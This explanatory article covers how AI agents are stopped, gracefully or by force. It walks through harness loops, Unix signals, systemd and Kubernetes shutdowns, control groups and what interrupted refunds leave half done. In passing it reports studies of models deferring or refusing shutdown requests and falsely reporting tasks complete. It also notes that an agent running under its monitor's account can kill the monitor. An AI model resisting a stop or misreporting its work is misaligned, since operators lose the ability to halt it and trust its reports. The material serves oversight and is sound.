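# Graceful and forced termination of AI agents

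## What are the two ways to stop an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop, turning the model's text into actions such as database changes, payments or emails. Its operator, the person or company running it, may need to stop it partway because a customer has withdrawn an order or the agent is doing something nobody wanted. In graceful termination, the operator sends a request to stop, which the agent or its software carries out, with a chance to clean up first. In forced termination, or a kill, the operator ends the agent from outside, with no cooperation or cleanup by the agent. Operating systems have long offered both for ordinary programs, but stopping an agent is more complicated because more than one part of it can receive a request and much of its work takes effect on other people's computers.

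### The agent loop

A language model only produces text and, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, "never runs anything on its own". Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, calls the program that turns this text into actions a *harness*. The harness sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured piece of text that names a tool and supplies its arguments. If the model returns a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the result to the conversation and sends everything to the model again. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from start to stop.

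An agent that closes customers' accounts might make four tool calls when a customer asks to leave. It marks the account closed in the company's database, refunds 80 dollars through a payment service, emails the customer a confirmation, and starts a background job that exports the customer's data. Each is a side effect, a change that a tool call makes outside the run. The model can describe a refund in prose, but no money moves until the harness executes the call. In *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law might govern the halting of AI systems, Perez (2026) concludes that because the model's output becomes action only through conventional software, an operator can impose a halt in that software, whatever the model has written.

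*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) counts a side effect as done at its commit point, after which the tool that made it can no longer withdraw it by itself. The email commits when it is handed over for delivery, and the refund commits with the request that makes the payment service move the money. Composing the email and working out the refund amount happen earlier, so a stop can simply discard that work. The export job is awkward because its start commits as soon as the job scheduler accepts it, but the export itself continues for some time after the tool call has returned.

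Without outside intervention, a run ends when the model returns an answer with no tool call. The model can be wrong about when to do this. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) describe a simulated telecom-support case in which the model declared the task done with the customer's connection at 27.5 megabits per second, though the task required at least 200. The harness ended the run because of that declaration. They conclude that frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents, should not control the flow of a task based on the model's reports alone. Harnesses commonly have their own limits as well. For example, Crewroom, the desktop harness that Joshi built, ends a run after about 100 steps.

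### Where a run keeps its state

Stopping an agent is complicated because a run has state in four places rather than in one program's memory, and a stop in one place does not necessarily affect the others.

The first is the model's context, the text that the model receives with each request. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, resends the conversation every time, so each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. The requests are stateless, so the provider's server does not have to store the previous one. Stopping the model mid-reply therefore loses little more than part of that reply.

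The harness holds the run's current state in memory, such as which tool calls are still open and which messages are waiting. It may also keep a log or checkpoints (saved copies of the state from which the run can resume) on disk. Joshi's rule is that the harness should write a call with side effects to the log before the tool starts, so that a crash at least leaves evidence that the call may have gone through.

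The local machine holds the files the agent has changed and any commands still running, which are separate programs that the harness started. Bolin notes that a coding agent's main output is often the code it leaves on the user's machine, and the closing message is only a report on it.

For the account-closing agent, nearly everything that matters is in the fourth place, outside services: the database record, the 80 dollars, the email and the export job. Some tools run there too. Anthropic runs web searches and certain code on its own servers, and a single request can start several of these operations before the operator's harness receives any response. An operator who shuts down the harness during that time has no direct control over them.

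### Cooperation and its absence

Graceful termination requires an AI agent's cooperation, while forced termination works without it. Temporal's *Cancellation and termination* draws the same distinction for a workflow engine, which is software that runs long business processes and tracks their progress. A cancellation sends a request to the process's own code, which can then release resources, undo earlier steps and notify other systems before the process closes. A termination closes the process immediately without notifying its code, so it works even when the process is too broken to respond.

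Developers have to write the cleanup that runs after a stop request. For the account-closing agent, they must decide in advance whether the cleanup should finish a half-finished closure or undo it. A harness that exits immediately on receiving a stop request has nominally terminated gracefully, but it may leave the same mess as a kill.

Cooperation here means that the code has to check for the cancellation request. *Nexus* (2026) tests this with a twelve-stage task in which each stage waits 200 milliseconds and then writes a record. The experimenters sent the same cancellation request after the third record in all 24 runs. In half of the runs, the code checked for a cancellation before every write, and all of these stopped after stage three. In the other half, it did not check, and every run went through all twelve stages, writing eight or nine records after the system had responded to the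 cancellation. Temporal's engine has a similar dependence. A long-running step learns of a cancellation only when it sends a heartbeat, a periodic sign of life, so a step that never sends one runs to completion.

*Airlock* (2026), a proposal for containing damage in groups of agents, compares the stop controls that come with agent frameworks and finds that they mostly stop running work cooperatively. The exceptions it names force a stop by killing a process.

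A single stop can also be graceful for one part of an agent and forced for another. For example, when a user presses Stop, the harness may kill the running command as part of its own graceful stop.

### Who receives the request

A stop request can go to the model, the harness or a remote tool, and these behave so differently that a reader learns almost nothing from "we told the agent to stop".

A request to the model is a message added to the conversation. The model reads it on the next pass through the loop and may or may not comply. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests whether models comply by inserting shutdown requests into recorded conversations, and counts deferrals and refusals as non-compliance. The message can also arrive late. In Anthropic's software kit for building agents, a message sent during tool calls reaches the model only after those calls finish, so if an operator types "stop" during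 the refund call, the model reads it after the call has finished.

The same kit has a separate interrupt function, which goes to the harness. It ends the model's response partway through and leaves the session open. Messages the operator sent earlier that the model had not yet read still arrive afterwards, so an old instruction could set the agent working again just after the interrupt. OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, the interface through which other programs control Codex, likewise has separate functions for adding text for the model to read and for requesting cancellation of the current turn. A third function, still experimental, stops commands left running in background terminals.

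A stop request can thus be graceful for the harness without ever reaching the model. If the run does not resume, the model processes nothing further. If it does resume, the model receives only the information about the stop that the harness has written into the conversation. *Agentao* (2026), a design for such a harness, converts each cancelled call into a result message. The wording needs care, because Joshi warns of a case in which a stop closes a pending approval question and the model then receives a message that a person denied the action, when nobody did.

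The harness can pass a stop request to a remote tool, but another party's software decides what to do with it. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, lets a harness ask to cancel a request, but *Airlock* quotes its rule that the receiver "is not obligated to actually stop the work". Local tools can also keep running after a stop request. Joshi interrupted Crewroom from the keyboard during a 30-second command, in the mode where it handles a single task and exits. The harness immediately recorded the command as aborted before completion, but the command kept running and completed its side effect in all three trials.

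### Pauses, timeouts and revoked credentials

Several other controls hold an agent back without stopping it, though they are easily mistaken for a stop. An approval pause, for example, suspends a run until a person accepts or rejects an action, such as the refund. The run then continues once the decision arrives. Temporal keeps its pause feature separate from cancellation and termination because those two close a process for good. Khan describes what product names and documentation lead an operator to reasonably expect from these controls, but does not treat these expectations as formal promises. During an approval pause, no side effect that needs approval should occur before the decision. Once the caller has seen a cancellation or a timeout take effect, no further side effect of the run should occur.

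A timeout sets when a stop begins but not the method. When time runs out, the harness may send the tool a stop request, kill it, or give up waiting while it keeps running. Joshi found a case of this last outcome in Crewroom, where a command with a three-second limit counted as timed out but kept running, completed its side effect and held up the turn for 45 seconds.

Revoking a credential (the password or digital key that gives the agent access to a service) removes that access but doesn't stop the run. If the company withdraws the payment key, the refund call fails, but the harness passes the error to the model and the loop continues. Perez points out that a program cut off from one tool may retry, use another tool or take a different route. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) accordingly lists revoking access as a separate shutdown step, alongside cancelling running and pending tasks and disabling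 schedules.

### Two channels

A kill differs in kind from a request to stop, not just in force. A request is a message, however firmly it is worded, and repeating it has no effect on code that never checks for one.

| | Graceful termination | Forced termination |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Through the harness, and sometimes through the model or a tool | Around the target, through the operating system, the workflow engine or whoever runs the machine |
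| Needs | A target that works well enough to receive the request and act on it | Control over the process or machine |
| Typical failure | Code never checks, or the receiver ignores or declines the request | Work continues elsewhere, or the program starts again |
| Guarantee | If the cleanup runs to its end, a state that the developer planned for; no guarantee that the run will stop | An end to the process; no guarantee about the state it leaves |

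A stop request can sometimes succeed where a kill fails, so a kill is not simply a stronger request. Suppose the export job is already running on another server. A working harness that receives a stop request can look up the job's identifier and cancel the job, provided that somebody wrote the code for it. Killing the harness destroys the only program keeping track of the job, and the export continues. The reverse case, where a kill succeeds and a request fails, is more familiar. A harness stuck in a faulty loop will never respond to a request, but a kill ends it at once.

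Perez also notes that the effect of a kill depends on which part of the system it stops. Shutting down the server that runs the harness leaves the model available to everyone else, and someone can restart the program on another machine. Stopping the model's servers leaves the harness running, with tool calls already issued. Cutting the power may corrupt the logs that would show what happened. None of these methods can recall an email that the agent has already sent.

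The law has so far tended to treat graceful and forced termination as the same thing. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act calls for a stop button or similar procedure that lets a high-risk system "come to a halt in a safe state". Forced termination can halt the system, but reaching a safe state requires cleanup, which depends on the agent's cooperation. Perez observes that the Act neither defines a safe state nor explains how a system reaches one. It is not obvious, for example, what the safe state would be for an account that the database shows as closed while its owner is still waiting for 80 dollars.

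## How do operating systems ask a program to stop, and how do they force it?

An agent's harness is an ordinary program, so its operator can stop it the same way as any other. On Linux and other Unix-like systems, the operator does this with signals, which are short numbered messages that the kernel (the core of the operating system) delivers to a process (a running program). The operator sends SIGTERM (number 15) to ask the process to stop, or SIGKILL (number 9) to kill it.

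### SIGTERM and SIGKILL

Operators send both signals with the `kill` command. The name is misleading because the command sends SIGTERM by default, which only asks a program to stop, according to its GNU manual entry, *kill*. The sender must either hold a special privilege or run under the same user account as the target, according to *kill(2)*, the Linux manual page for the underlying system call. An agent that can run shell commands under the same account as its monitor therefore has permission to kill the monitor.

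Suppose the operator sends SIGTERM to the harness of the account-closing agent. The kernel records the signal as pending and acts on it the next time it is about to hand the processor back to the harness. What it does depends on how the harness was set up to treat the signal. *signal(7)*, the Linux overview of signals, lists the options. By default, the process ends immediately, without cleanup. The harness can instead ignore the signal or catch it with a handler, a function written by the developer. When a handler returns, the program resumes where the signal interrupted it, so a handler that only prints "shutting down" does not stop the program. Many handlers set a flag, and the program exits when its main loop next checks the flag. Stopping also depended on such a check in the *Nexus* experiment.

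A process can also block SIGTERM temporarily, for example during a database write, and the signal then stays pending until the process unblocks it. Standard signals do not queue, so a process that is sent ten SIGTERMs while blocking them receives only one.

The commands a harness starts inherit some of these choices. If the harness ignores SIGTERM, so does every command it launches, unless the command changes the setting itself. Handlers are not inherited, because their code belongs to the harness, so a newly launched program goes back to the default. SIGTERM can therefore kill a command immediately even if the harness that launched it has careful cleanup code.

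The kernel carries out SIGKILL itself. No process can catch, block or ignore it, and none of the target's own code runs afterwards. Processes also cannot catch, block or ignore SIGSTOP, which suspends a process without ending it.

### What a kill cleans up

When a process dies, the kernel frees its memory and closes its open files and its sockets (the endpoints of its network connections), but it does not finish the program's work. A killed program does not run the functions it had registered to run at exit, and output still in its own buffers never reaches the file. The manual page *_exit(3)* lists the same omissions for a call that a program uses to end itself immediately. Data the program had already passed to the kernel survives, so a log or a source file can break off in the middle of a line.

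Lock files stay behind too, because the kernel treats them like any other file. A lock file's presence marks something as in use, so the next run may fail to start because the file is still there. The kernel closes the connection to the payment service, but it cannot recall a refund request already sent over it.

### Processes that SIGKILL cannot end

A process in what Linux calls uninterruptible sleep typically does not respond even to SIGKILL. Down (2024), in *Creating controllable D state (uninterruptible sleep) processes*, explains that the usual cause is a transfer in which a disk or other device reads or writes the process's memory directly. The kernel has to keep that memory in place until the device finishes, so it delays the kill until then, or forever if the device never finishes. Down also shows how to produce the condition on purpose by freezing a filesystem. If a process then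 tries to change something on it, SIGKILL does not end the process until somebody unfreezes the filesystem.

The exception is narrower than the name suggests, because Linux has had a killable form of this wait since version 2.6.25. A fatal signal can end a killable wait because the process will never run its own code again. Down ended one such process with a plain SIGTERM, and found 539 lines in the kernel's source that refer to killable waits. A harness is unlikely to get stuck this way while it waits for a model's reply, since signals can interrupt an ordinary network wait. A command it started that reads or writes a failing disk is more likely to get stuck. Often the only remedy left is a reboot, but Down calls automatic reboots dangerous because they may lose state and hide the fault that caused the problem.

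### Escalation in systemd

Operators rarely send the two signals by hand. On most Linux systems, a program called systemd starts and supervises background services, and stops them using a fixed procedure described in *systemd.kill(5)*. If the service has its own stop command, systemd runs that first. It then sends the signal configured as `KillSignal`, normally SIGTERM, followed immediately by another signal that wakes any suspended process so that it can respond. It waits for the time set as `TimeoutStopSec`, which is 90 seconds by default according to Arch Linux's *systemd-system.conf*, and then sends `FinalKillSignal`, normally SIGKILL, to anything still running.

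Operators can change both the first and last steps of this procedure, and some changes remove the guarantee that the service will stop. An operator can turn off the final kill. Developers sometimes replace SIGKILL with a signal that makes the process write its memory to disk for debugging as it exits, which for a harness would include the current conversation with the model. But a program can catch or ignore such a signal, so a service that is stuck or badly written may keep running after the last step. If processes remain even after SIGKILL, because they are in uninterruptible sleep, systemd marks the service as failed and leaves the operator to decide what to do next.

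### Escalation in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines, follows a similar sequence with a shorter default time limit. It runs programs in containers, isolated environments that each hold a program and its files, and groups the containers into pods. Deleting a pod starts a countdown, which lasts 30 seconds unless the operator changes it. Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* describes an optional `preStop` hook, a step that developers can add to run before the program receives SIGTERM. The time this step takes counts toward the same limit.

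Suppose the account-closing agent runs in a pod whose hook waits 20 seconds to give the company's work queue time to stop sending the agent new customers. The agent has just asked the payment service for a refund, and the reply will arrive 35 seconds after the deletion.

| Seconds since deletion | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The 30-second clock and the hook both start; the harness keeps working |
| 20 | The hook ends and the harness receives SIGTERM, with 10 seconds left for cleanup |
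| 30 | SIGKILL ends every process still running in the pod |
| 35 | The payment service replies to a harness that no longer exists |

A hook that is still running at 30 seconds gets a single two-second extension, which leaves the harness almost no time to shut down. The wait can also exceed 30 seconds if the Kubernetes software on that machine restarts during it, because the full period then begins again.

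SIGTERM goes to process 1 in each container, the first process that started there. According to *kill(2)*, a machine's process 1 receives only signals it has installed handlers for, which protects the system from accidental shutdown. Linux treats a container's first process in much the same way. If a harness runs as process 1 without a SIGTERM handler, the signal that would end it elsewhere has no effect, and the harness keeps making tool calls until it is killed with SIGKILL.

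Operators can also force a deletion by setting the grace period to zero. Kubernetes then removes its record of the pod without waiting for the machine to confirm that the processes have ended, and they may keep running indefinitely. This frees the pod's name, so a second pod can start under the same name while the first is still running. If the pods run an agent that issues refunds, both could issue the same refund, which is worse than a slow shutdown.

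### When the grace period is too short

OpenStack is open-source software for running a cloud, and its Nova component creates virtual machines and moves them between physical ones. Moving a running virtual machine takes a series of messages between the two hosts, so stopping Nova halfway can do damage. In OpenStack's *Graceful Shutdown*, SIGTERM makes the Nova service on each host stop accepting new requests through its main message queue. A second queue stays open for the messages that unfinished moves still need. Nova waits up to 160 seconds for these tasks and logs the ones it is waiting for. It then cuts off any that are still unfinished, which OpenStack warns can leave virtual machines "in an unwanted state". After 180 seconds in total, the service exits regardless.

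These limits work only if the external supervisor waits at least as long, so OpenStack tells operators to set the stop timeout in systemd or Kubernetes to 180 seconds or more. With systemd's default of 90 seconds, the kill would arrive 70 seconds before Nova had finished waiting for its tasks, and with Kubernetes' default of 30 seconds it would arrive 130 seconds before, even if Nova's cleanup code were faultless. OpenStack still labels the feature experimental, and its warning describes a known risk but not how often it occurs. The design is still a good model for a harness, which could refuse new tool calls after a stop request while still receiving the results of those already under way.

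### Killing a whole tree of processes

SIGKILL sent to one process ends only that process. If the harness has started a test suite, the test suite is a child process and keeps running after the harness is killed. The kernel reassigns it to process 1 or to another process designated to adopt orphaned processes, and this new parent has no information about what the command was for.

Process groups are the oldest way to stop several processes at once. A harness can put a command and everything it starts into one group, then signal every member by sending the signal to the group's number with a minus sign in front. But a program can leave its group, as many background services do when they start. `kill` also reports success if it delivered the signal to at least one member, so the sender cannot tell from the result whether every member received it.

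Control groups are harder to escape. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's reference document for them, describes a tree of groups in which every process belongs to exactly one. A new process starts in its parent's group, and moving it out of the part of the tree assigned to its user requires write access higher in the tree, which the operator can withhold. Writing 1 to a group's `cgroup.kill` file sends SIGKILL to every process in that group and all groups below it. This works even while processes are starting new ones, whereas a script that killed processes from a list could miss any that started after it made the list. Another file shows whether any live process remains, so the operator can confirm that the kill succeeded. The kernel can also freeze a group, which gives someone time to inspect its processes before deciding whether to kill them.

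By default, systemd applies its stop procedure to every process in a service's control group. Another setting stops only the main process, but systemd's manual advises against it because the other processes can keep running while the service counts as stopped. A third setting, `mixed`, sends SIGTERM to the main process alone and later SIGKILL to any processes left in the group. This suits a harness that knows the order in which to shut down its own commands. Kubernetes similarly sends its final SIGKILL to all processes remaining in the containers. None of these methods reaches other machines, so they can't stop the export job on another server.

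### Supervisors that restart what an operator has killed

A supervisor keeps services running, and it can treat a process that an operator killed as if it had crashed, and restart it. In systemd, the `Restart` setting controls this. The default is "no" in the version of the manual that EuroLinux publishes, but operators commonly change it for services that should always be available. According to the same manual, systemd treats termination by SIGTERM as a clean exit, so a service set to restart only on failure stays down after a SIGTERM but restarts after a SIGKILL. Operators can avoid unwanted restarts by telling systemd to stop the service instead of signalling the process directly, because systemd does not restart a service that it was asked to stop.

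Kubernetes restarts containers by default after any exit. It makes the first attempt immediately and then waits 10 seconds, 20, 40 and so on, up to five minutes. Deleting the pod ends these restarts, but most pods belong to a controller, a component that keeps a set number of copies running, and the controller creates a nearly identical replacement. To stop the program, the operator has to reduce the number of copies to zero. Kubernetes warns that even under a policy of never restarting, containers may run again unexpectedly after lost connections or a restart of its own software.

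An unwanted restart is mostly a nuisance for a web server, but an agent harness that saves checkpoints may load the latest one and continue the run that the operator meant to end. If the process was killed after sending the 80-dollar refund but before saving the next checkpoint, the restarted run may send the refund again.

### Agents as processes

In most agent frameworks, the kernel cannot single out one agent. Ke (2026) points out in *Quine* that frameworks such as LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI typically keep several agents as objects inside one process, so a signal that kills the process kills all of them. Stopping a single agent therefore requires the framework's own functions. Quine instead runs each agent as a Unix process, which lets operators signal, kill or limit it with standard tools, including control groups. Only the agent's harness runs locally, while the model stays on its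 provider's servers.

Quine's agents delegate work by starting child agents, which are child processes. Given 1,000 files to search and only eight turns of the loop, one agent produced a tree of 36 sessions on three levels. Killing only the top agent would not stop the other 35, so the operator needs a process group or a control group to stop them all. An agent running out of context can also replace itself with a fresh copy of the program, and one did so nine times in a single task. The process number stays the same, so a kill signal sent to that number still reaches the agent. But the replacement discards any signal handler, and a SIGTERM that arrives before the new copy has installed its own would end the agent without cleanup. Ke demonstrates delegation and the handling of long documents but does not measure how well agents stop, so the case for using Quine to stop agents rests on the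 known behaviour of Unix.

Ke also identifies one way in which Unix processes are a poor model for agents. An agent that has taken a wrong approach should be able to undo its changes and still remember why the approach was wrong. Killing it does the reverse, erasing the conversation in the harness's memory but leaving the edited files in place.

Handlers, grace periods and control groups work on whatever part of an agent runs on the operator's own machine, such as its harness, just as they do on a database server. But a database server keeps nearly all its important state on its own disk, and can repair it from there when it restarts after a kill. The account-closing agent's important state is in outside services, which the operator's kernel can't control.

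The time limits also fit agents poorly. Thirty seconds is ample for a web server to finish a few page requests, but an agent's tool call may run a long test suite or wait for another agent to finish its entire task. Cleanup can also be slow. A conventional SIGTERM handler runs a few predetermined steps, while a harness that asks the model to tidy up must wait for at least one more reply and then for the tool calls in it. Operators can lengthen the grace period, but this also gives a misbehaving harness more time to act. In the Kubernetes example, the reply about the refund arrived five seconds after the kill, so the operator must check with the payment service to find out whether the customer received the 80 dollars.

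## What can a stop leave half done?

A stop can happen at any point in a tool call, and what it leaves behind depends on when it happens. Suppose the account-closing agent's harness saves a checkpoint after every tool call. It has marked the account closed, saved a checkpoint and moved on to the 80-dollar refund when an operator kills it with SIGKILL. Later someone restarts the harness from its latest checkpoint, and the model resumes the task.

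### Five moments in one refund

| When the kill lands | At the payment service | In the harness's saved record | What a resumed model would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the harness sends the request | No refund | Account closed, no refund | Refund still due (correct) |
| After sending, before the commit point | No refund yet, but the request may still go through | Account closed, no refund | Refund still due (wrong if the request goes through) |
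| After the commit point, before the reply arrives | 80 dollars refunded | Account closed, no refund | Refund still due (wrong) |
| After the reply arrives, before the harness saves it | 80 dollars refunded | Account closed, no refund | Refund still due (wrong) |
| After the harness saves the reply | 80 dollars refunded | Account closed, refund made | Refund done, email next (correct) |

The saved record is identical in the first four rows. By the fourth moment the harness had received the payment service's reply, but the reply was only in memory, so the kill erased it. A resumed model that relies on the record would therefore send the customer 80 dollars a second time after a kill at the third or fourth moment, and might do so after a kill at the second.

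The agent framework LangGraph behaves in much this way. According to the documentation from LangChain, the company behind it, LangGraph saves checkpoints only between steps, and a resumed run executes the interrupted step again from the beginning. If a developer had put the refund and the email into one step and the run was killed between the two, the restarted run would issue the refund again before sending the email.

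Joshi's rule of logging a call before the tool starts improves the record but doesn't complete it. The log for rows two to four would then read "refund started, no result", but it would read the same if the kill came after the log entry and before the request was sent.

The harness must still tell the model something about the open call, and a wrong guess can make the agent less likely to finish its task. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) froze agents just after a database write in a simulated set of everyday applications. They varied whether the database held the write and, separately, whether the agent's history reported success or failure, then let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. A false success message cut the share of tasks completed from 45 to 28 percent when the write was missing, and a false failure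 message cut it from 49 to 38 percent when the write was present. Marking every open call as failed is therefore no safer in principle than marking every one as successful. The experiment does not show how well models would handle a message that the outcome is unknown.

### The unknown outcome

After a kill at any of the first four moments, the operator knows only that no record of the refund exists, and the refund may still have gone through. LangChain advises developers to treat missing local records as "unknown" and to ask the provider what happened before they continue or try to reverse anything.

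The refund either happened or did not, and only the harness's information about it is uncertain. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) makes this distinction in its catalogue of errors between agents and tools, and identifies three ways that acting on a guess can go wrong. Repeating the refund may pay the customer twice, assuming it succeeded may leave the customer with nothing, and reversing it without checking may charge 80 dollars to a customer who never received them. The paper adds that databases sharing a transaction run a recovery protocol that eventually resolves such uncertainty. A third-party tool runs no such protocol with its caller, so the outcome stays unknown until the tool offers a way to check it.

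*Nexus* reports an experiment on the third moment in the table. The experimenters gave an agent a six-stage task and crashed it after an outside service had stored stage three but before the agent had recorded it. They did this 24 times, six under each of four arrangements. Without a journal (a running record of completed stages), the restarted agents repeated all three stages, producing 18 duplicates in six runs. With a journal that paused at the uncertain stage, the agents did nothing further until the caller ordered a retry, and each of the six retries then repeated stage three. A journal whose developer had wrongly declared the stage safe to repeat also produced six duplicates. Duplicates disappeared only when the outside service recognised repeated requests. All 24 runs ended with the correct final output, so checking only the output would not have revealed any of the duplicates.

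If the agent was stopped at the third or fourth moment, the payment service's list of refunds shows whether the refund went through. The second moment is harder, because the list may be empty only because the request has not taken effect yet. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured the difference across 25,930 runs in simulated services, some of which timed out and left the agent without a reply, much like a restarted harness. Frontier models told to act exactly once checked before retrying. They duplicated the action in 0.5 percent of runs when the request had taken effect and only the reply was lost, but in 56 percent when the request was still on its way and the check found nothing.

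Li also proves that more careful checking cannot remove this problem. An agent that always completes a lost refund within some time *T* must resend it before *T*. Suppose the first request was only slow, and takes effect later than *T* plus the lag before new refunds appear in the service's list. Nothing the agent can read before it resends distinguishes this request from a lost one, so it resends and the customer receives the money twice.

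The proof fails if the service guarantees a maximum delay, because an agent could then wait for both that delay and the lag to pass before checking. Few services publish such a limit. When Li drew delays from a range of 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour still prevented fewer duplicates than using an idempotency key, which lets the receiver recognise a repeated request.

Killing an agent can also destroy the information needed to find out what it did. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that replaces a cloud credential. The provider creates the new credential, but the agent fails before recording its identifier. After restarting from an earlier checkpoint, the agent requests a second credential and manages that one. The first stays active but untracked, and nothing in the agent's records would prompt an operator to look for it.

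### How often a kill leaves an unknown outcome

A short calculation with invented figures gives a sense of scale. Suppose an agent makes one outside change in every 20-second cycle, and 0.4 seconds pass between the commit point and the moment the harness has saved the result. A kill at a random time lands in that gap with probability 0.4 / 20, or 2 percent. One agent killed once will probably be fine. If an operator kills 50 such agents together, the chance that at least one has made a change without recording it is

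1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64,

or about 64 percent, and the expected number is one.

The 2 percent leaves out requests that had been sent but not yet committed. If that stage adds 0.3 seconds, the share of kills with an outcome in doubt rises to 3.5 percent, and the chance of at least one such kill among 50 rises to about 83 percent. The operator also can't tell from the record which agent is affected, and so has to check every agent whose next recorded step would have been a refund.

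The formula also assumes that the agents are at unrelated points in their cycles and that the services respond normally. Operators often kill agents when something has gone wrong, and a malfunctioning payment service may commit refunds promptly but reply late. If replies arrive ten seconds late, the gap grows to 10.4 seconds in a 30-second cycle, and killing all 50 agents at once would leave about 17 of them with an unrecorded refund.

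### Locks, files and unfinished sequences

A killed harness can leave a lock file on the operator's own systems, which can block the next run and mislead people about whether the worker is still running. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a system for scientific agents that uses a lock file to mark ownership of a project and a separate signal, which expires unless the worker renews it, to mark activity. A system that doesn't separate the two may show a dead worker as "running". Expiring locks add delay, however. When a worker was killed in another *Nexus* test, its replacement had to wait for a 90-second claim on the task to expire, and a job that normally took about seven seconds took 108.

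Partial files are easier to prevent. A program can write a complete new copy to a temporary file, then replace the old file with it in one operation, so a kill leaves either the old version or the new one intact. The system in *Research-Native by Construction* writes its checkpoints atomically, so each one is saved completely or not at all. After a crash, it also looks for runs that started but never ended, because the crash may have cut off the index that lists them.

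A database migration, which changes the structure or format of stored data, may take many operations. If the database can treat them as one transaction, a kill before the end undoes them all. Otherwise the kill leaves some records in the new format and others in the old, and software that expects one format may fail on records in the other. Running the migration again from the start may convert some records twice. Li's simulated services include a similar fault, in which a batch of new records times out after the first half is added, and the correct response is to find and add only the missing ones.

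Agents often handle such half-finished work badly. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined recorded runs in which a block of model-written code failed after some of its changes had taken effect. In 30 of the 143 confirmed cases whose outcome they could determine, the agent's attempt to recover did lasting harm. Adjusted for how they drew the sample, the rate is 24.6 percent (95 percent interval, 15.6 to 34.4). Twenty of the 30 attempts duplicated an earlier change, four deleted something unrelated to the task, such as the contents of a shopping cart that existed before the run, and six made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. The code failed because of ordinary programming errors, most cases came from one simulated shopping application, and few of the models were recent, so the rate is not an estimate for killed agents. It does suggest that restarting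 an agent and leaving it to clean up is risky.

A kill can also leave later steps undone. If it comes just after the harness saves the refund, the customer has the money but no email, and the data export never starts. A restarted run could finish both, if the system has a way to resume it. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026), a study of agent systems deployed in containers, found that 88.5 percent of those running work in the background had no way to resume an interrupted run. Of the systems that needed lasting state, 37 percent lost it on an ordinary restart, so they are unprotected even in the case shown in the last row of the refund table. Of the 22 systems in the study that create sandboxes (isolated environments for running code) or other billable resources, 14 either never released them or released them only in shutdown code that a kill skips, so an operator who kills such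 an agent may keep paying for its machines.

### Memory left on the model's server

A stop can also leave text behind in the software that runs the model. A model server can keep the intermediate results it has computed for earlier text in a key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. If an application deletes abandoned work from the conversation but continues with the same cache, the model still processes the deleted text. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, list this among the ways a rollback can be incomplete, and cite a finding that the decision changed in 25 of 63 audited cases.

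In *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested agents that had to send a sensitive file to an approved recipient. An earlier branch, which the application had rejected and deleted, named an attacker's address instead. The test covered 63 cases: seven openly available models, each with three routes by which the address could enter the branch and three degrees of insistence. The request for the final decision never contained the attacker's address. The model still sent the file to the attacker in 25 cases when it kept the cache from before the deletion, but never when the cache was rebuilt from the remaining conversation. Overwriting the address in the old cache with neutral text of equal length eliminated all 25 failures, so the deleted content itself was responsible. Deleting the branch with LangGraph's own rollback function did not help, because that function restores the conversation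 but has no control over the cache.

Zhang and Yang planted the misleading text on purpose, so the 25 cases don't measure how often ordinary agents fail. Results also varied widely by model, with two failing in all nine of their cases and three in none. The problem occurs only when an application keeps a session's cache after deleting part of the conversation. Many servers are unaffected because they reuse cached work only where it matches text in the new request. Zhang and Yang could not determine how commercial providers' hidden caches behave.

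For this residue, unusually, a kill can be cleaner than a graceful stop. Ending the process that holds the cache destroys the cache, and a full restart prevented the failure in all 63 cases. A graceful stop that keeps the session open for later use can preserve the cache.

### What a graceful stop can get wrong

A grace period gives the agent time to act as well as to clean up. LangChain describes a graceful shutdown, called a drain, in which LangGraph finishes the current round of steps and saves a checkpoint before it stops. If the account-closing agent is about to send its refund when the drain begins, the refund goes out and the harness records it. That is fine if the customer is owed the money, but not if the operator is stopping the agent because it has been refunding the wrong people. A drain also has no time limit, so LangChain tells developers to add one.

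Cleanup can also fail. In LangGraph, a developer can attach a recovery function to a step, such as one that refunds a payment when a later part of the step fails. If that function raises an error, the framework treats the step as if it had no recovery function. Cleanup that changes outside services also goes through the same five moments as the original action. Suppose the harness responds to a stop by reversing the 80-dollar refund. If the grace period runs out after the reversal commits but before the harness records it, the operator has two payments to trace, and the record may show the wrong balance for both.

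A model may also report a clean finish that did not happen. In Li's simulations, agents reported the task as completed in 90 percent of the runs in which they had duplicated an action. Pakhomov and colleagues found that, in runs of a planning benchmark, 393 of the 1,074 tasks that agents declared done still contained a wrong value that the agent's history showed as correctly set.

A model can also make the opposite error and report that nothing has changed when something has. Wang and colleagues asked models to label their progress during customer-support tasks. Among the five that did worst in the middle of a task, 82 to 90 percent of the wrong labels were errors of this kind. An operator who relied on such a report after a stop would have reason to run the whole task again.

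The harness's own status can be just as misleading. In the *Nexus* cancellation experiment, the system marked all 24 tasks as cancelled and charged nothing for them, although half had run all twelve stages.

The evidence for a rushed final step is weaker. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) argues that agents compromise on safety under the pressure of recognizing that they cannot complete a task within its constraints. A model told that it has 30 seconds left might likewise skip checking that the refund is going to the right customer. This is an inference from a different kind of pressure, and it applies only if the harness passes the deadline to the model.

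### The two sets of risks compared

| | After a kill | After a stop request |
|---|---|---|
| Further side effects | Requests already sent, and work running elsewhere | The same, plus whatever the agent finishes or starts during the grace period |
| Outcome of the last side effect | Unknown if the kill lands before the harness saves the result | On record if the reply arrives in time |
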